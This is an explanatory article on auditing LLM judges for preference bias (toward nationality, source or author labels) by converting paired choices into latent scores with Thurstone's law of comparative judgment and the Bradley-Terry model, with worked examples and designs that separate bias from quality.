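# Measuring preference bias in language models with Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

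## What preference bias is and why choices are turned into scores

Preference bias is a systematic tendency to favour an option because of a feature that should not count, such as a job applicant's nationality or the name on an essay. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show this bias when they pick, rank or grade things. Researchers can measure it by giving a model many comparisons and turning its choices into a score for each option on a single scale. One way to do this is the law of comparative judgment, a method from psychology that Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago published in 1927 to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting.

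### How a language model chooses or rates

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of them. If a prompt shows two texts marked A and B and asks for one letter, the model's "choice" is the letter it outputs. A rating is likewise the number it outputs, such as 7 out of 10.

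An LLM that chooses between, ranks or rates items is called an LLM judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) mentions the use of LLM judges to rank chatbot responses, score versions of a model, filter generated candidates and sort documents. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a single trial as a random process. The inputs are a question, two responses, the wording of the prompt and the settings, which include the order of the responses. The output is A, B or a tie, or a score from 1 to 10 if the judge is given one response at a time.

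The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Part of this variation is deliberate and comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how the model chooses a token from its probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At temperatures above zero, the model draws a token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose it gives the letter A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs will produce A about 70 times. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most probable token, so it should answer A every time.

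In practice the answer can vary even then, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its last digit. In common floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026), the order of the sums inside an LLM depends on what else the hardware is processing at that moment. A provider usually runs several prompts together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a prompt can get a different answer in a batch than it gets alone. When the top two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can change which one ranks first. If the judge writes out some reasoning before its verdict, one changed word early on can also change the rest of the text.

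Bias is a lean in one direction that persists over many repetitions. This variation alone is not bias, since a judge that picks each of two equally good texts half the time is noisy but fair.

### What counts as preference bias

Bias toward a social group is the most familiar kind. For example, a prompt might describe two people applying for the same flat, one Norwegian and one Nigerian, with the same income and references, and ask the judge which of them the landlord should accept. If the judge picks the Norwegian well over half the time across many such prompts, nationality is affecting its choices when it should not. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses comparisons of this general form. It presents the two groups as options A and B, swaps the letters in a second version of the prompt, and has the model answer each version 25 times.

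A named source can have the same effect. A judge might compare two news summaries of equal quality, one labeled with the name of a national newspaper and the other with the name of an obscure blog, and then compare them again with the names swapped. A judge that goes by the writing should choose the same summary both times or show no consistent preference. If its choice follows the newspaper's name, it has a bias toward that source.

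The third example is the model's own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as the tendency of an LLM judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This is harder to establish than the other two biases, since a strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem about earlier tests. It describes preference bias as favouring certain outputs independent of their underlying quality, which is difficult to measure because a test must separate the bias from real differences in quality.

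Someone also has to decide which features should not count. A newspaper's name is reasonable evidence of which summary is more likely to be accurate, but it is irrelevant to which one reads more clearly. The same choices could therefore be biased for one question and sensible for the other, so auditors have to choose the question before they can identify bias.

### The idea of a hidden scale

Suppose you lift two weights, one in each hand, and say which is heavier. If one weighs 100 grams and the other 200, you will be right every time. If they weigh 100 and 104 grams, you will be right more often than not, but the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier because your impression of each weight shifts a little from one lift to the next.

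Those impressions can be placed on a line that runs from "feels light" to "feels heavy". If the lighter weight feels like 10 on average and the heavier one like 11, the impressions on one lift might still be 10.6 and 10.4, and you will give the wrong answer. This happens more often when the two averages are closer together. Someone who sees only your answers can therefore infer that a pair you get right 95% of the time is further apart on your line than a pair you get right 60% of the time.

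Items are the things being compared. An item's latent score is its estimated average position on the hidden line, and its noise is the random scatter around that position. An item's choice proportion against another item is the share of their comparisons that it wins. Researchers observe only the choice proportions and infer the scores from them.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone applied this reasoning to the seriousness of crimes, which has no physical unit. If 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart in seriousness than B and C are. Most people would understand and accept this comparison.

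The line does not have to exist anywhere, either. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and declined to say whether the process behind a judgment was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since the law did not depend on it. This makes the law convenient to apply to an LLM. A latent score summarises how the model chooses, without implying that the model has feelings about the options or contains a matching number.

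### What Thurstone proposed, and why psychologists liked comparisons

Before Thurstone, researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that deals with sensation, spent much of their time on lifted weights and shades of grey. Thurstone had to teach this material and found it dull. As he recalled in *The Measurement of Value*, he began to ask his students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He tabulated the proportion of students who gave each answer and looked for a theory that would fit the whole table. His test was whether the theory could be used to recover a few erased proportions from the rest.

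Thurstone published the theory in 1927. *Psychophysical Analysis* starts from the observation that the same stimulus does not always produce the same impression. Earlier methods used this inconsistency to find the smallest difference that people could notice, while Thurstone used it as the unit of measurement. The law of comparative judgment, set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, relates the proportion of times that one item is chosen over another to the distance between them, how much the impression of each varies, and any correlation between those variations. The law has five progressively simpler versions, ending with Case V.

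Thurstone soon applied the law to prejudice. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, 239 Chicago undergraduates saw all 210 pairs from a list of 21 nationalities and races. In each pair, they had to underline the one they would rather associate with, even if they were guessing. The scores reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of about three percentage points, which is good for a deliberately mixed group of students. Thurstone also suggested using the spread of the scores to compare how prejudiced groups are. A tolerant group would give proportions close to 50%, so its scores would be closer together than a prejudiced group's. An audit of an LLM for bias toward social groups uses much the same idea almost a century later.

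An LLM is in one respect a better subject than those undergraduates, because an auditor can put the same pair to it hundreds of times. The law applies most directly to a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times, which few people would sit through. Thurstone instead had many students judge each pair once, and had to assume that their opinions varied in the way the law requires. Researchers have begun to apply his approach to LLMs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for instance, bases its forced-choice questions on Thurstone's model.

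Why not just ask for a score out of ten? Psychologists had several complaints about ratings:

- People read the numbers differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 5. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give this as a reason why absolute scores may be unreliable.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever is put in front of them, some stick to the ends or the middle of the scale, and some are lenient with everything. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, treats these habits as threats to the accuracy of personality questionnaires.
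- A careful rater has to remember earlier answers to stay consistent. A comparison needs only the two things in view.

The last complaint has some experimental support. Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, had people judge the physical strength of 82 men from photographs, both by rating them from 1 to 7 and by picking the stronger of two. Participants answered much faster when comparing, but the average ratings and the scores from comparisons correlated at above 0.95, so the ratings were still useful. Not all of these complaints apply to an LLM. If every prompt starts a fresh conversation, the judge has no earlier answers to remember, but it can still be lenient or give nearly everything the same score.

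### Why win rates are not enough

An item's win rate depends on which items it was compared with, so an item that wins 68 of its 100 comparisons is not necessarily more popular than one that wins 32.

Suppose a judge likes two texts, P and Q, equally well. The test also includes a weak text and a strong one. P and Q would each beat the weak text 80% of the time and the strong text 20% of the time. By chance, the schedule pairs P mostly with the weak text and Q mostly with the strong one.

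| Text | Wins against the weak text | Wins against the strong text | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% |
| Q | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32% |

The win rates of P and Q differ by 36 percentage points even though the judge has no preference between the two texts. If P and Q had different author labels, an auditor who compared only the win rates would wrongly report a large bias.

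The mathematician Ernst Zermelo addressed the same problem in 1929, when he worked out how to rank players from the results of their games. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) traces the now standard solution to him, though it is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each player gets a score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to Thurstone's. Both are fitted by finding the scores that best account for all the results together. P and Q have the same record against each rival, so they get the same score, however often they met each one. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of machine translation, reports both fitted scores and win rates, and notes that the fitted model takes the strength of opponents into account, while the win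 rate treats all wins equally.

A balanced schedule solves part of the problem. If P and Q were each compared 50 times with each rival, both would win half their comparisons. But their win rates would still depend on which rivals were included. If a second weak text were added and P were compared equally often with all three rivals, its win rate would rise from 50% to 60% without any change in P. Win rates also compress large differences because they cannot exceed 100%. On Thurstone's scale, the step from beating a rival 95% of the time to beating it 99% of the time is nearly seven times as long as the step from 50% to 54%.

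Scores correct for which items were compared with each other, but they do not show why an item won. If a judge favors long answers, long answers will get high scores. To find the effect of a label, an auditor has to vary the label on purpose.

### An audit with three author labels

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to pick the better of two short texts and wants to know whether the judge's choices depend on who wrote them. An auditor collects some short texts and labels each one "written by a person" (H) or "written by an AI" (A), or leaves it unlabeled (N). An item is a text together with its label, if it has one. The judge is asked which of two texts is better written, and the author's identity should not affect its answer.

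The unlabelled texts, N, help show whether the judge favours the human label or disfavours the AI label. Suppose that H beats A in 60% of comparisons between equally good texts. Either preference could produce this result, so comparing only H with A reveals the size of the gap but not its cause. If H also beats N 60% of the time, while A and N are evenly matched, the judge favours the human label. If H and N are evenly matched and A loses to both more often than not, the judge disfavours the AI label. N is an imperfect reference point, because the style of an unlabelled text may still hint at its author.

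The auditor first builds items that differ in label but not in quality, and decides whether the judge will see pairs, triplets (three items at once) or single items to rate. The auditor then sets the order of the options in the prompt, the number of repeats and the list of pairs to compare. After running the prompts, the auditor converts the choice proportions into latent scores, checks that a single scale can account for the choices, and reports the distances between H, A and N and their uncertainty.

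## The law of comparative judgment and how scores are calculated

In mathematical form, the law of comparative judgment is a single equation, which an auditor solves for the distances between latent scores.

### Deriving the law

Suppose that each time a judge compares items i and j, each item takes a value on the hidden scale, and the item with the higher value wins. Item i's values follow a normal distribution with mean μᵢ (its latent score) and standard deviation σᵢ (its noise), and item j's values follow one with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ.

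Item i wins whenever its value minus j's value is above zero. That difference also follows a bell curve, with an average of μᵢ − μⱼ and a standard deviation of

σᵢⱼ = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two items' values in the same comparison. The chance that i wins is the share of this curve that lies above zero:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / σᵢⱼ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

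For example, two weights might feel like 10 and 11 on average. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The heavier weight is then judged heavier with a probability of Φ(1/1.41), which is 76%. If the standard deviation for each weight falls to 0.5, the probability rises to 92%.

To go from a proportion to a distance, the auditor looks up its z-value, the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. The z-value of 50% is 0, and the z-value of 69% is 0.496. Multiplying by the noise of the difference gives the distance:

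μᵢ − μⱼ = z × σᵢⱼ

This is Thurstone's original form of the law. The correlation term covers anything that moves both values at once. In his example, a judge in a generous mood sees two handwriting samples as slightly better than usual. Shared shifts cancel out in the difference, so a positive correlation makes the better item win more reliably. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a mediocre sample looks worse beside an excellent one than it would alone. For two items with noise of 1 and scores 1 apart, the better item wins 76% of the time with no correlation, 84% with a correlation of 0.5 and 72% with a correlation of −0.5.

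For a single judge, Thurstone defined the scale by spacing its points so that each item's values form a normal distribution, or bell curve. This is always possible for one item, but the scale needs one spacing that works for every item. Such a spacing may not exist, so the definition may not fit a given set of choices.

### Thurstone's five cases

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, because each new proportion adds another unknown if every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone's five cases avoid this by making progressively stronger assumptions.

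| Case | Whose judgments | Correlation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, who sees each pair many times | The same for every pair | Can differ between items |
| II | Many judges, who each see each pair once | The same for every pair | Can differ between items |
| III | Either | Zero | Can differ between items |
| IV | Either | Zero | Differs only slightly |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal for all items |

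An LLM that answers the same prompt hundreds of times fits Case I, and Thurstone's students fit Case II. Thurstone thought it safe to assume that a group's opinions of an item form a bell curve, unless prejudice had split the group into camps. An auditor who pools many texts under one label faces the same issue, because differences between texts then affect the results as differences between people would. If the label "written by an AI" helped half the texts and hurt the other half, a single bell curve would describe the pooled results badly.

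Case IV simplifies calculation by hand. It replaces the square root in the full equation with 0.707 × (σᵢ + σⱼ), which is a close approximation when the noise of two items differs by no more than about half. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful. He considered Case V fit for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal noise without a test. Case V nonetheless became the most popular version, according to *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011).

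The assumption about correlations is also less restrictive than Thurstone believed. *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) showed that the correlations only have to be equal, not zero. If the noise and correlations are equal, the difference has the same noise for every pair, which is all the calculation needs. Mosteller could easily imagine a set of attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but found it hard to imagine one in which they were all zero.

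### Case V by hand

Suppose the auditor pools the texts under each label and treats H, N and A as three items. H beats N in 69% of comparisons, N beats A in 69%, and H beats A in 80%. The corresponding z-values are 0.496, 0.496 and 0.842. If the standard deviation of the difference is set to 1, each z-value is also the distance between the two items.

The auditor writes the distances in a grid, with a minus sign where the row's item loses more often than it wins, and averages each row.

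| | Against H | Against N | Against A | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 0.496 | 0.842 | +0.446 |
| N | −0.496 | 0 | 0.496 | 0 |
| A | −0.842 | −0.496 | 0 | −0.446 |

The row averages are the scores, because the average distance from H to all three items is H's score minus the average score, and the auditor can set the average score to zero. H is as far above N as N is above A, so the human label raises a text's score about as much as the AI label lowers it, compared with having no label.

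The auditor checks the fit by converting the scores back into proportions. H scores 0.446 above N, and N scores 0.446 above A, so the predicted win rate is 67% for H against N and for N against A. H scores 0.892 above A, which predicts that H will win 81% of the time. The observed proportions were 69%, 69% and 80%.

The predictions are off because the two short distances do not add up to the long one. If H is 0.496 above N and N is 0.496 above A, H should be 0.992 above A and beat it 84% of the time. H beat A only 80% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.842. No three points on a line can match all three distances, so averaging the rows spreads the 0.150 discrepancy evenly, taking 0.05 from each short distance and adding 0.05 to the long one. Mosteller proved that this is the least-squares solution, meaning no other scores give a smaller sum of squared differences between the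 fitted and observed distances.

Chance could easily explain a misfit of this size. With 100 comparisons per pair, an observed proportion typically differs from its true value by four or five percentage points. With 10,000 per pair, it would typically differ by less than half a point, so the same misfit would suggest that one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Row averages weight every distance equally, though some distances are much less certain than others. Thurstone pointed out that proportions of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable as measures of distance. With 100 comparisons for each, the z-value for 99% is about three times as uncertain as the one for 55%, because the bell curve is thin in its tails and a few different choices there change the z-value a lot. Thurstone worked out weights to correct for this, but in 1951 Mosteller still called the computations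 for such methods "unmercifully extensive".

Computers removed that obstacle, and researchers now mostly use maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The program starts with trial scores, works out the chance of each result under those scores, and multiplies the chances together. It then adjusts the scores until the product stops rising. In practice it adds logarithms, since the product of hundreds of probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. For Case V, the quantity to maximise is

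the sum, over all ordered pairs, of (times i beat j) × ln Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ)

Suppose the audit has 100 comparisons for each pair. Trial scores of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 predict that H beats A 73% of the time, which is lower than the observed rate. The best scores are +0.449, 0 and −0.449, and they make the observed choices about 34 times as probable as the trial scores do. Tsukida and Gupta prove that any local maximum of the sum being maximized is also a global maximum, so a search that keeps increasing the sum will not get stuck on the wrong scores.

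These scores are almost the same as the row averages because the three pairs had equal numbers of comparisons. The two methods' results differ more when the numbers are unequal. If the auditor had compared H with A only 10 times, with 8 wins for H, the row averages would still give H a score of 0.446, but maximum likelihood would give 0.485 because it gives more weight to the two pairs with 100 comparisons each. Maximum likelihood can also handle missing pairs, which leave empty cells in the grid used for row averages. A prompt that shows three items at once needs a different likelihood because the judge no longer makes a single choice between two items.

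### Choosing the zero and the unit

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the predictions. Without a further rule, infinitely many sets of scores would fit equally well. The two usual rules are to make the scores add up to zero or to fix one item's score at zero (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). For the audit, the natural choice is to fix N's score at zero, so that the other two scores show the effect of each label.

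In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna chose between six universities for a possible semester abroad. With Stockholm fixed at 0, London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561. The difference of 0.421 means that a student would choose London over Paris with a probability of 66%. Stockholm is the least popular of the six, but its score of 0 doesn't measure whether the students would enjoy a semester there. As Cattelan notes, two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. A researcher can also place the items of two separate studies on one scale only if the studies share at least one item.

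The unit is also arbitrary, because the probabilities would stay the same if every score and every amount of noise doubled. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* therefore sets the noise to 1, but researchers differ over which noise to set.

That 2025 paper and *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) set the noise of the difference between two items to 1. Thurstone instead set the noise of each item to 1, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which scores a language model's preferences among 500 items, does the same. The difference then has noise of √2, so every score is √2 times as large. H's score in the audit rises from 0.446 to 0.631, even though the judge's choices are the same.

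*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) uses a third unit, in which two items are 1 apart when the better one wins 75% of the time. Scores in this unit are 1.48 times as large as scores in the unit where the noise of the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Readers therefore need to know the unit of a reported bias, such as 0.9, before comparing it with another result. Comparing results from two different judges is also a problem because each judge has its own amount of noise.

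### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has a similar S-shaped path from 0 to 1. With scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that i wins is

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the distance between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one option beats the other. If H beats N in 69 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 2.23 to 1 and the distance is 0.80. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the two models as versions of the same regression, logistic for Bradley-Terry and probit for Thurstone. Both can be fitted by maximum likelihood.

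Bradley-Terry scores are larger because the unit is different. To convert a Thurstone distance, with the noise of the difference set to 1, an auditor can multiply by about 1.7. The exact factor is 1.6 for proportions near 50%, 1.7 at 90% and almost 2 at 99%. If the noise of each item is 1, the factor is about 1.2. The audit's row averages look like this in each unit:

| What counts as 1 | Score of H | Score of A | Distance from H to A |
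|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the difference | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| Noise of each item | +0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 |
| The distance at which the better item wins 75% | +0.66 | −0.66 | 1.32 |
| One unit of log-odds (Bradley-Terry) | +0.73 | −0.73 | 1.46 |

Every row gives H a 67% chance of beating N and an 81% chance of beating A. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry give noticeably different predictions only when one option almost always wins. Suppose P beats Q 90% of the time and Q beats R 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts that P will lose to R about once in 190 comparisons, and Bradley-Terry predicts once in 82. It would take many hundreds of comparisons between P and R to tell which was right.

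Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry a matter of preference. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to compare political texts and chose Bradley-Terry because it is simple and widely used. Thurstone's model is more convenient for an auditor who wants to let the noise differ between items, because its equation already includes the noise.

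### When one item wins every time

Suppose H beats A in 10 comparisons out of 10. The z-value of 100% is infinite, so the row averages are infinite too. But 10 wins don't justify an infinite distance, because a judge that prefers H only 74% of the time would still choose it all 10 times in about one of every 20 sets of 10 comparisons.

A common remedy is to clip the proportion, which means replacing 100% with something slightly lower. Clipping at 95% gives a z-value of 1.64, and clipping at 99% gives 2.33. Nothing in the ten choices favours one limit over the other. If H still beats N 69% of the time and N still beats A 69% of the time, the gap between the row averages for H and A is 1.43 with the lower limit and 1.88 with the higher one, so changing the limit increases the measured bias by almost a third.

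A fixed limit also gives 10 wins out of 10 the same z-value as 1,000 out of 1,000. Tsukida and Gupta describe a better version that moves half a win from the winner to the loser. Ten out of 10 becomes 9.5 out of 10, with a z-value of 1.64, while 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5 out of 100, with a z-value of 2.58. Mosteller reports that researchers in his day usually left out z-values beyond about 2, but this discards the pairs on which the judge was most decided.

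Maximum likelihood often needs no remedy. Suppose the audit has 100 comparisons of H against N, 100 of N against A, and the ten that H won against A. H sometimes loses to N, and N sometimes loses to A, so these results limit how far apart H and A can be. The fitted distance is 1.08, well below both clipped answers, because the ten comparisons have little weight against the other 200.

This fails if an item wins every comparison with every rival. A higher score then always makes the results more probable, so the best score is infinite, as Cattelan points out. The usual solution is a prior, an assumption, made before seeing the choices, about which scores are plausible. It penalises extreme scores during fitting. Tsukida and Gupta suggest a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With this prior, stronger evidence still leads to a larger distance. If H and A are the only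 two items, they are 1.76 apart when H wins 10 out of 10 comparisons and 2.6 apart when H wins 100 out of 100.

The scores still depend on the choice of prior. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the distance after ten wins would be 2.3. A prior has the advantages over clipping that it applies to all the items in the same way and matters less as comparisons accumulate, whereas a clipping limit affects only the extreme pairs and its effect does not shrink with more data.

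Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk tested these remedies in 1,000 simulated experiments with six items, spaced so that each would beat the next one down 91% of the time. Plain maximum likelihood overestimated the distances on average, because nothing limited how far apart unanimous results could place the items. Deleting the unanimous results led to underestimates. A prior that favoured distances similar to those seen in the other pairs reduced the error.

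They had less success with Tsukida and Gupta's bell-curve prior, which narrowed the confidence intervals but moved the scores too far from their true values. Tsukida and Gupta had found in simulations that it worked consistently well. The two teams simulated different scores and numbers of judges, so neither result shows which prior suits an audit. A bell-curve prior pulls scores towards the middle, so it will tend to understate a large bias when there are few comparisons. An auditor can refit the scores with a wider prior and collect more comparisons if the scores change much. Repeating the same comparisons may not help if the judge runs at a temperature of zero.

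### Separate noise for each item

Case V assumes that all items are equally noisy. If they are not, two pairs of items can have the same win rate even though the items in one pair are further apart. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates this with three samples of handwriting, A, B and C, in which B has one and a half times the noise of A, and C has one and a half times the noise of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, so Case V would make the two distances equal. But the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because the extra noise in the second comparison makes B beat C more often than it would otherwise.

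Case III differs from Case V by letting each item have its own noise level. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone compared the two cases using 250 Chicago high-school pupils' choices between 13 nationalities and groups. The predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points under Case V and 2.5 under Case III. Case V's predictions were least accurate for choices involving Jews, the group toward which the pupils' attitudes varied most. Some of the improvement under Case III was inevitable, since it had 12 more adjustable numbers to fit the same 78 proportions. Thurstone also thought the errors in his noise estimates were "undoubtedly large".

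Noise can itself be informative in an audit. If A were much noisier than N, the AI label might be helping some texts and hurting others, which an average score would hide. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured LLMs' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and gave each outcome its own score and noise.

Thurstone calculated that Case III needs at least four items, which provide six proportions for six unknowns. The audit has only three items, which provide three proportions. Its misfit would disappear if the unlabelled texts had two thirds as much noise as the labelled ones, but other combinations of noise would also remove it, and three proportions are not enough to determine which is right. Even with four items, the model would fit perfectly whether or not it was true, so testing it requires more than four items.

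Published studies differ widely in how much data they have for each item. *How AI Systems Think About Education* queries all 10,296 possible pairs of its 144 items 10 times each, so every item appears in 1,430 comparisons, and it estimates a separate noise level for each item. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* has 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, or about 50 per item, and uses the same noise level for every item.

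Noise estimates depend on which pairs are compared, as well as how many. Two items with the same score each win half the time however noisy they are, so pairs with close scores give almost no information about noise. Estimating an item's noise requires some comparisons with items that score well above or below it. Mazeika and colleagues began with random pairs and then concentrated on pairs with similar scores. These later pairs help to order the items efficiently but add little information about noise.

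Some questions about noise can't be answered even with unlimited data. Cattelan gives an example with three items. In one version, each item has a variance (the square of the noise) of 1 and none are correlated. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the items are correlated. The difference between any two items has a variance of 2 in both versions, so both predict the same choices. An estimate that one label is noisier than another therefore depends on assuming that the correlations are zero, which the choices alone cannot confirm.

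## Building items that separate bias from real differences in quality

The distance between two latent scores measures how strongly a judge prefers one item, but it does not explain the preference. Suppose one text is better than another by 0.3, and the judge adds 0.2 because it favours the first text's author label. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the total of 0.5 means the first text wins 69% of the time. It would win just as often if it were better by 0.5 and the judge had no bias, or if the texts were equally good and the judge had a bias of 0.5. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what the distance should measure, and then build items that differ only in that.

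### Why comparisons alone cannot separate the two

A tempting shortcut is to leave the separation to the statistical model. The evaluator adds a term for a visible feature, such as elaborate wording, to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that item a beats item b become

(θₐ − θ_b) + c(xₐ − x_b)

where θ is an item's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Fitting the model would ideally give quality scores free of that taste. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that this is impossible if each item has its own free quality score and one fixed value of the feature.

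Adding any number to the quality of every elaborate text and subtracting it from c leaves every predicted choice unchanged. When an elaborate text is compared with a terse one, the quality difference rises by that number and the contribution of taste falls by the same amount. When two elaborate texts or two terse texts are compared, neither the quality difference nor the contribution of taste changes. No set of choices can therefore distinguish the two versions. The comparisons determine only the sum θ + cx for each item, up to the usual arbitrary zero.

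More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the sum of bias and quality difference, but they don't show how much each contributes. The distance of 0.5 in the opening example has a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 comparisons and about 0.013 with 10,000. However, a split of 0.3 and 0.2 predicts exactly the same win rate as a split of 0.5 and 0.

A fitting program with a prior still produces an estimate of c. The usual prior in effect assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature, so the program attributes any part of the scores that correlates with elaboration to the judge's bias. In a test of correcting scores for this estimated bias, fifteen LLM judges evaluated sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements. Some answers had empty elaboration added independently of quality, so the assumption held. For five judges, the corrected scores identified 20 to 32 percentage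 points more of the five best answers (82% instead of 50% for Llama-3.1-8B). No other judge's share changed by more than 7 points. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

An evaluator can test the assumption with a few trusted comparisons, applying the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never allowed a correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, in 6,000 trials for each number of comparisons. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it allowed a useful correction only 59% of the time.

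### Giving the same content two values of the feature

The proof depends on each item having one fixed value of the feature. If the evaluator writes the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and gives both one quality score, the quality terms cancel when the judge compares them. This leaves only the judge's preference between the two styles and any position effect, which the evaluator can estimate by showing the pair in both orders.

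*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests this paired design with four open-weight judges. Each judge compared six sets of 15 contents in two versions, giving 20,880 verdicts in total. The researchers analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality score for every version and once with a shared score for each content. With separate scores, they could move c by 0.5 and refit the other parameters without making the verdicts any less probable, for all 24 combinations of judge and set. With shared scores, one value of c fit the verdicts best, and the researchers could estimate it without a prior.

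They also varied the number of contents from 8 to 40, which increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. The table gives the evidence about c in nats, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the verdicts' probability under the best value of c to their probability under the worst value in the range tested.

| Contents | Separate quality scores | Shared quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
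| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

Even 10.8 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 49,000 to 1. With separate scores, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 no matter how many comparisons there are.

The shared score is an assumption, and it was reasonable here because the added clauses had no content. If the longer version of an answer explained something the shorter one left out, c would include a real improvement as well as the judge's taste.

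### Rotating three labels over three texts

An author label is easier to vary than elaboration, because the auditor can change the label without changing the text. In the running audit, the auditor labels three texts three times, so that each text carries H, N and A once. Suppose text 1 is better than the other two by 0.3, the human label adds 0.1 to a text's score, and the AI label subtracts 0.1. The true distance between the labels H and A is then 0.2.

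| Labelling | Text 1 (quality 0.3) | Text 2 (quality 0) | Text 3 (quality 0) | H minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H: 0.4 | N: 0 | A: −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | N: 0.3 | A: −0.1 | H: 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | A: 0.2 | H: 0.1 | N: 0 | −0.1 |

An auditor would report a bias of 0.5 from the first labelling alone, and a small bias in favour of AI from the third alone. Averaging all three labellings gives the correct bias of 0.2, because each text's quality counts once in favour of H and once against it, so it cancels out. Maximum likelihood can estimate the bias in one step if the model has one score for each text and one effect for each label, instead of nine unrelated scores.

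The auditor should average distances rather than win rates. If text 1 were better by 2 instead of 0.3, H would beat A 99%, 58% and 4% of the time in the three labellings. The average win rate of 53% corresponds to a distance of only 0.08, whereas averaging the three distances still gives 0.2. Using texts of similar quality reduces the error from averaging win rates. It also avoids pairs that one text almost always wins, which give little information about a small label effect.

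Showing the judge two copies of the same text with different labels would cancel out quality, but the win rate would be a poor measure of how much the label matters when the texts differ, as they do in the company's real use of the judge. With identical texts, the judge would have only the label to go on. In Thurstone's equation, the noise of the two texts would be almost perfectly correlated, so a tiny label effect could decide nearly every comparison.

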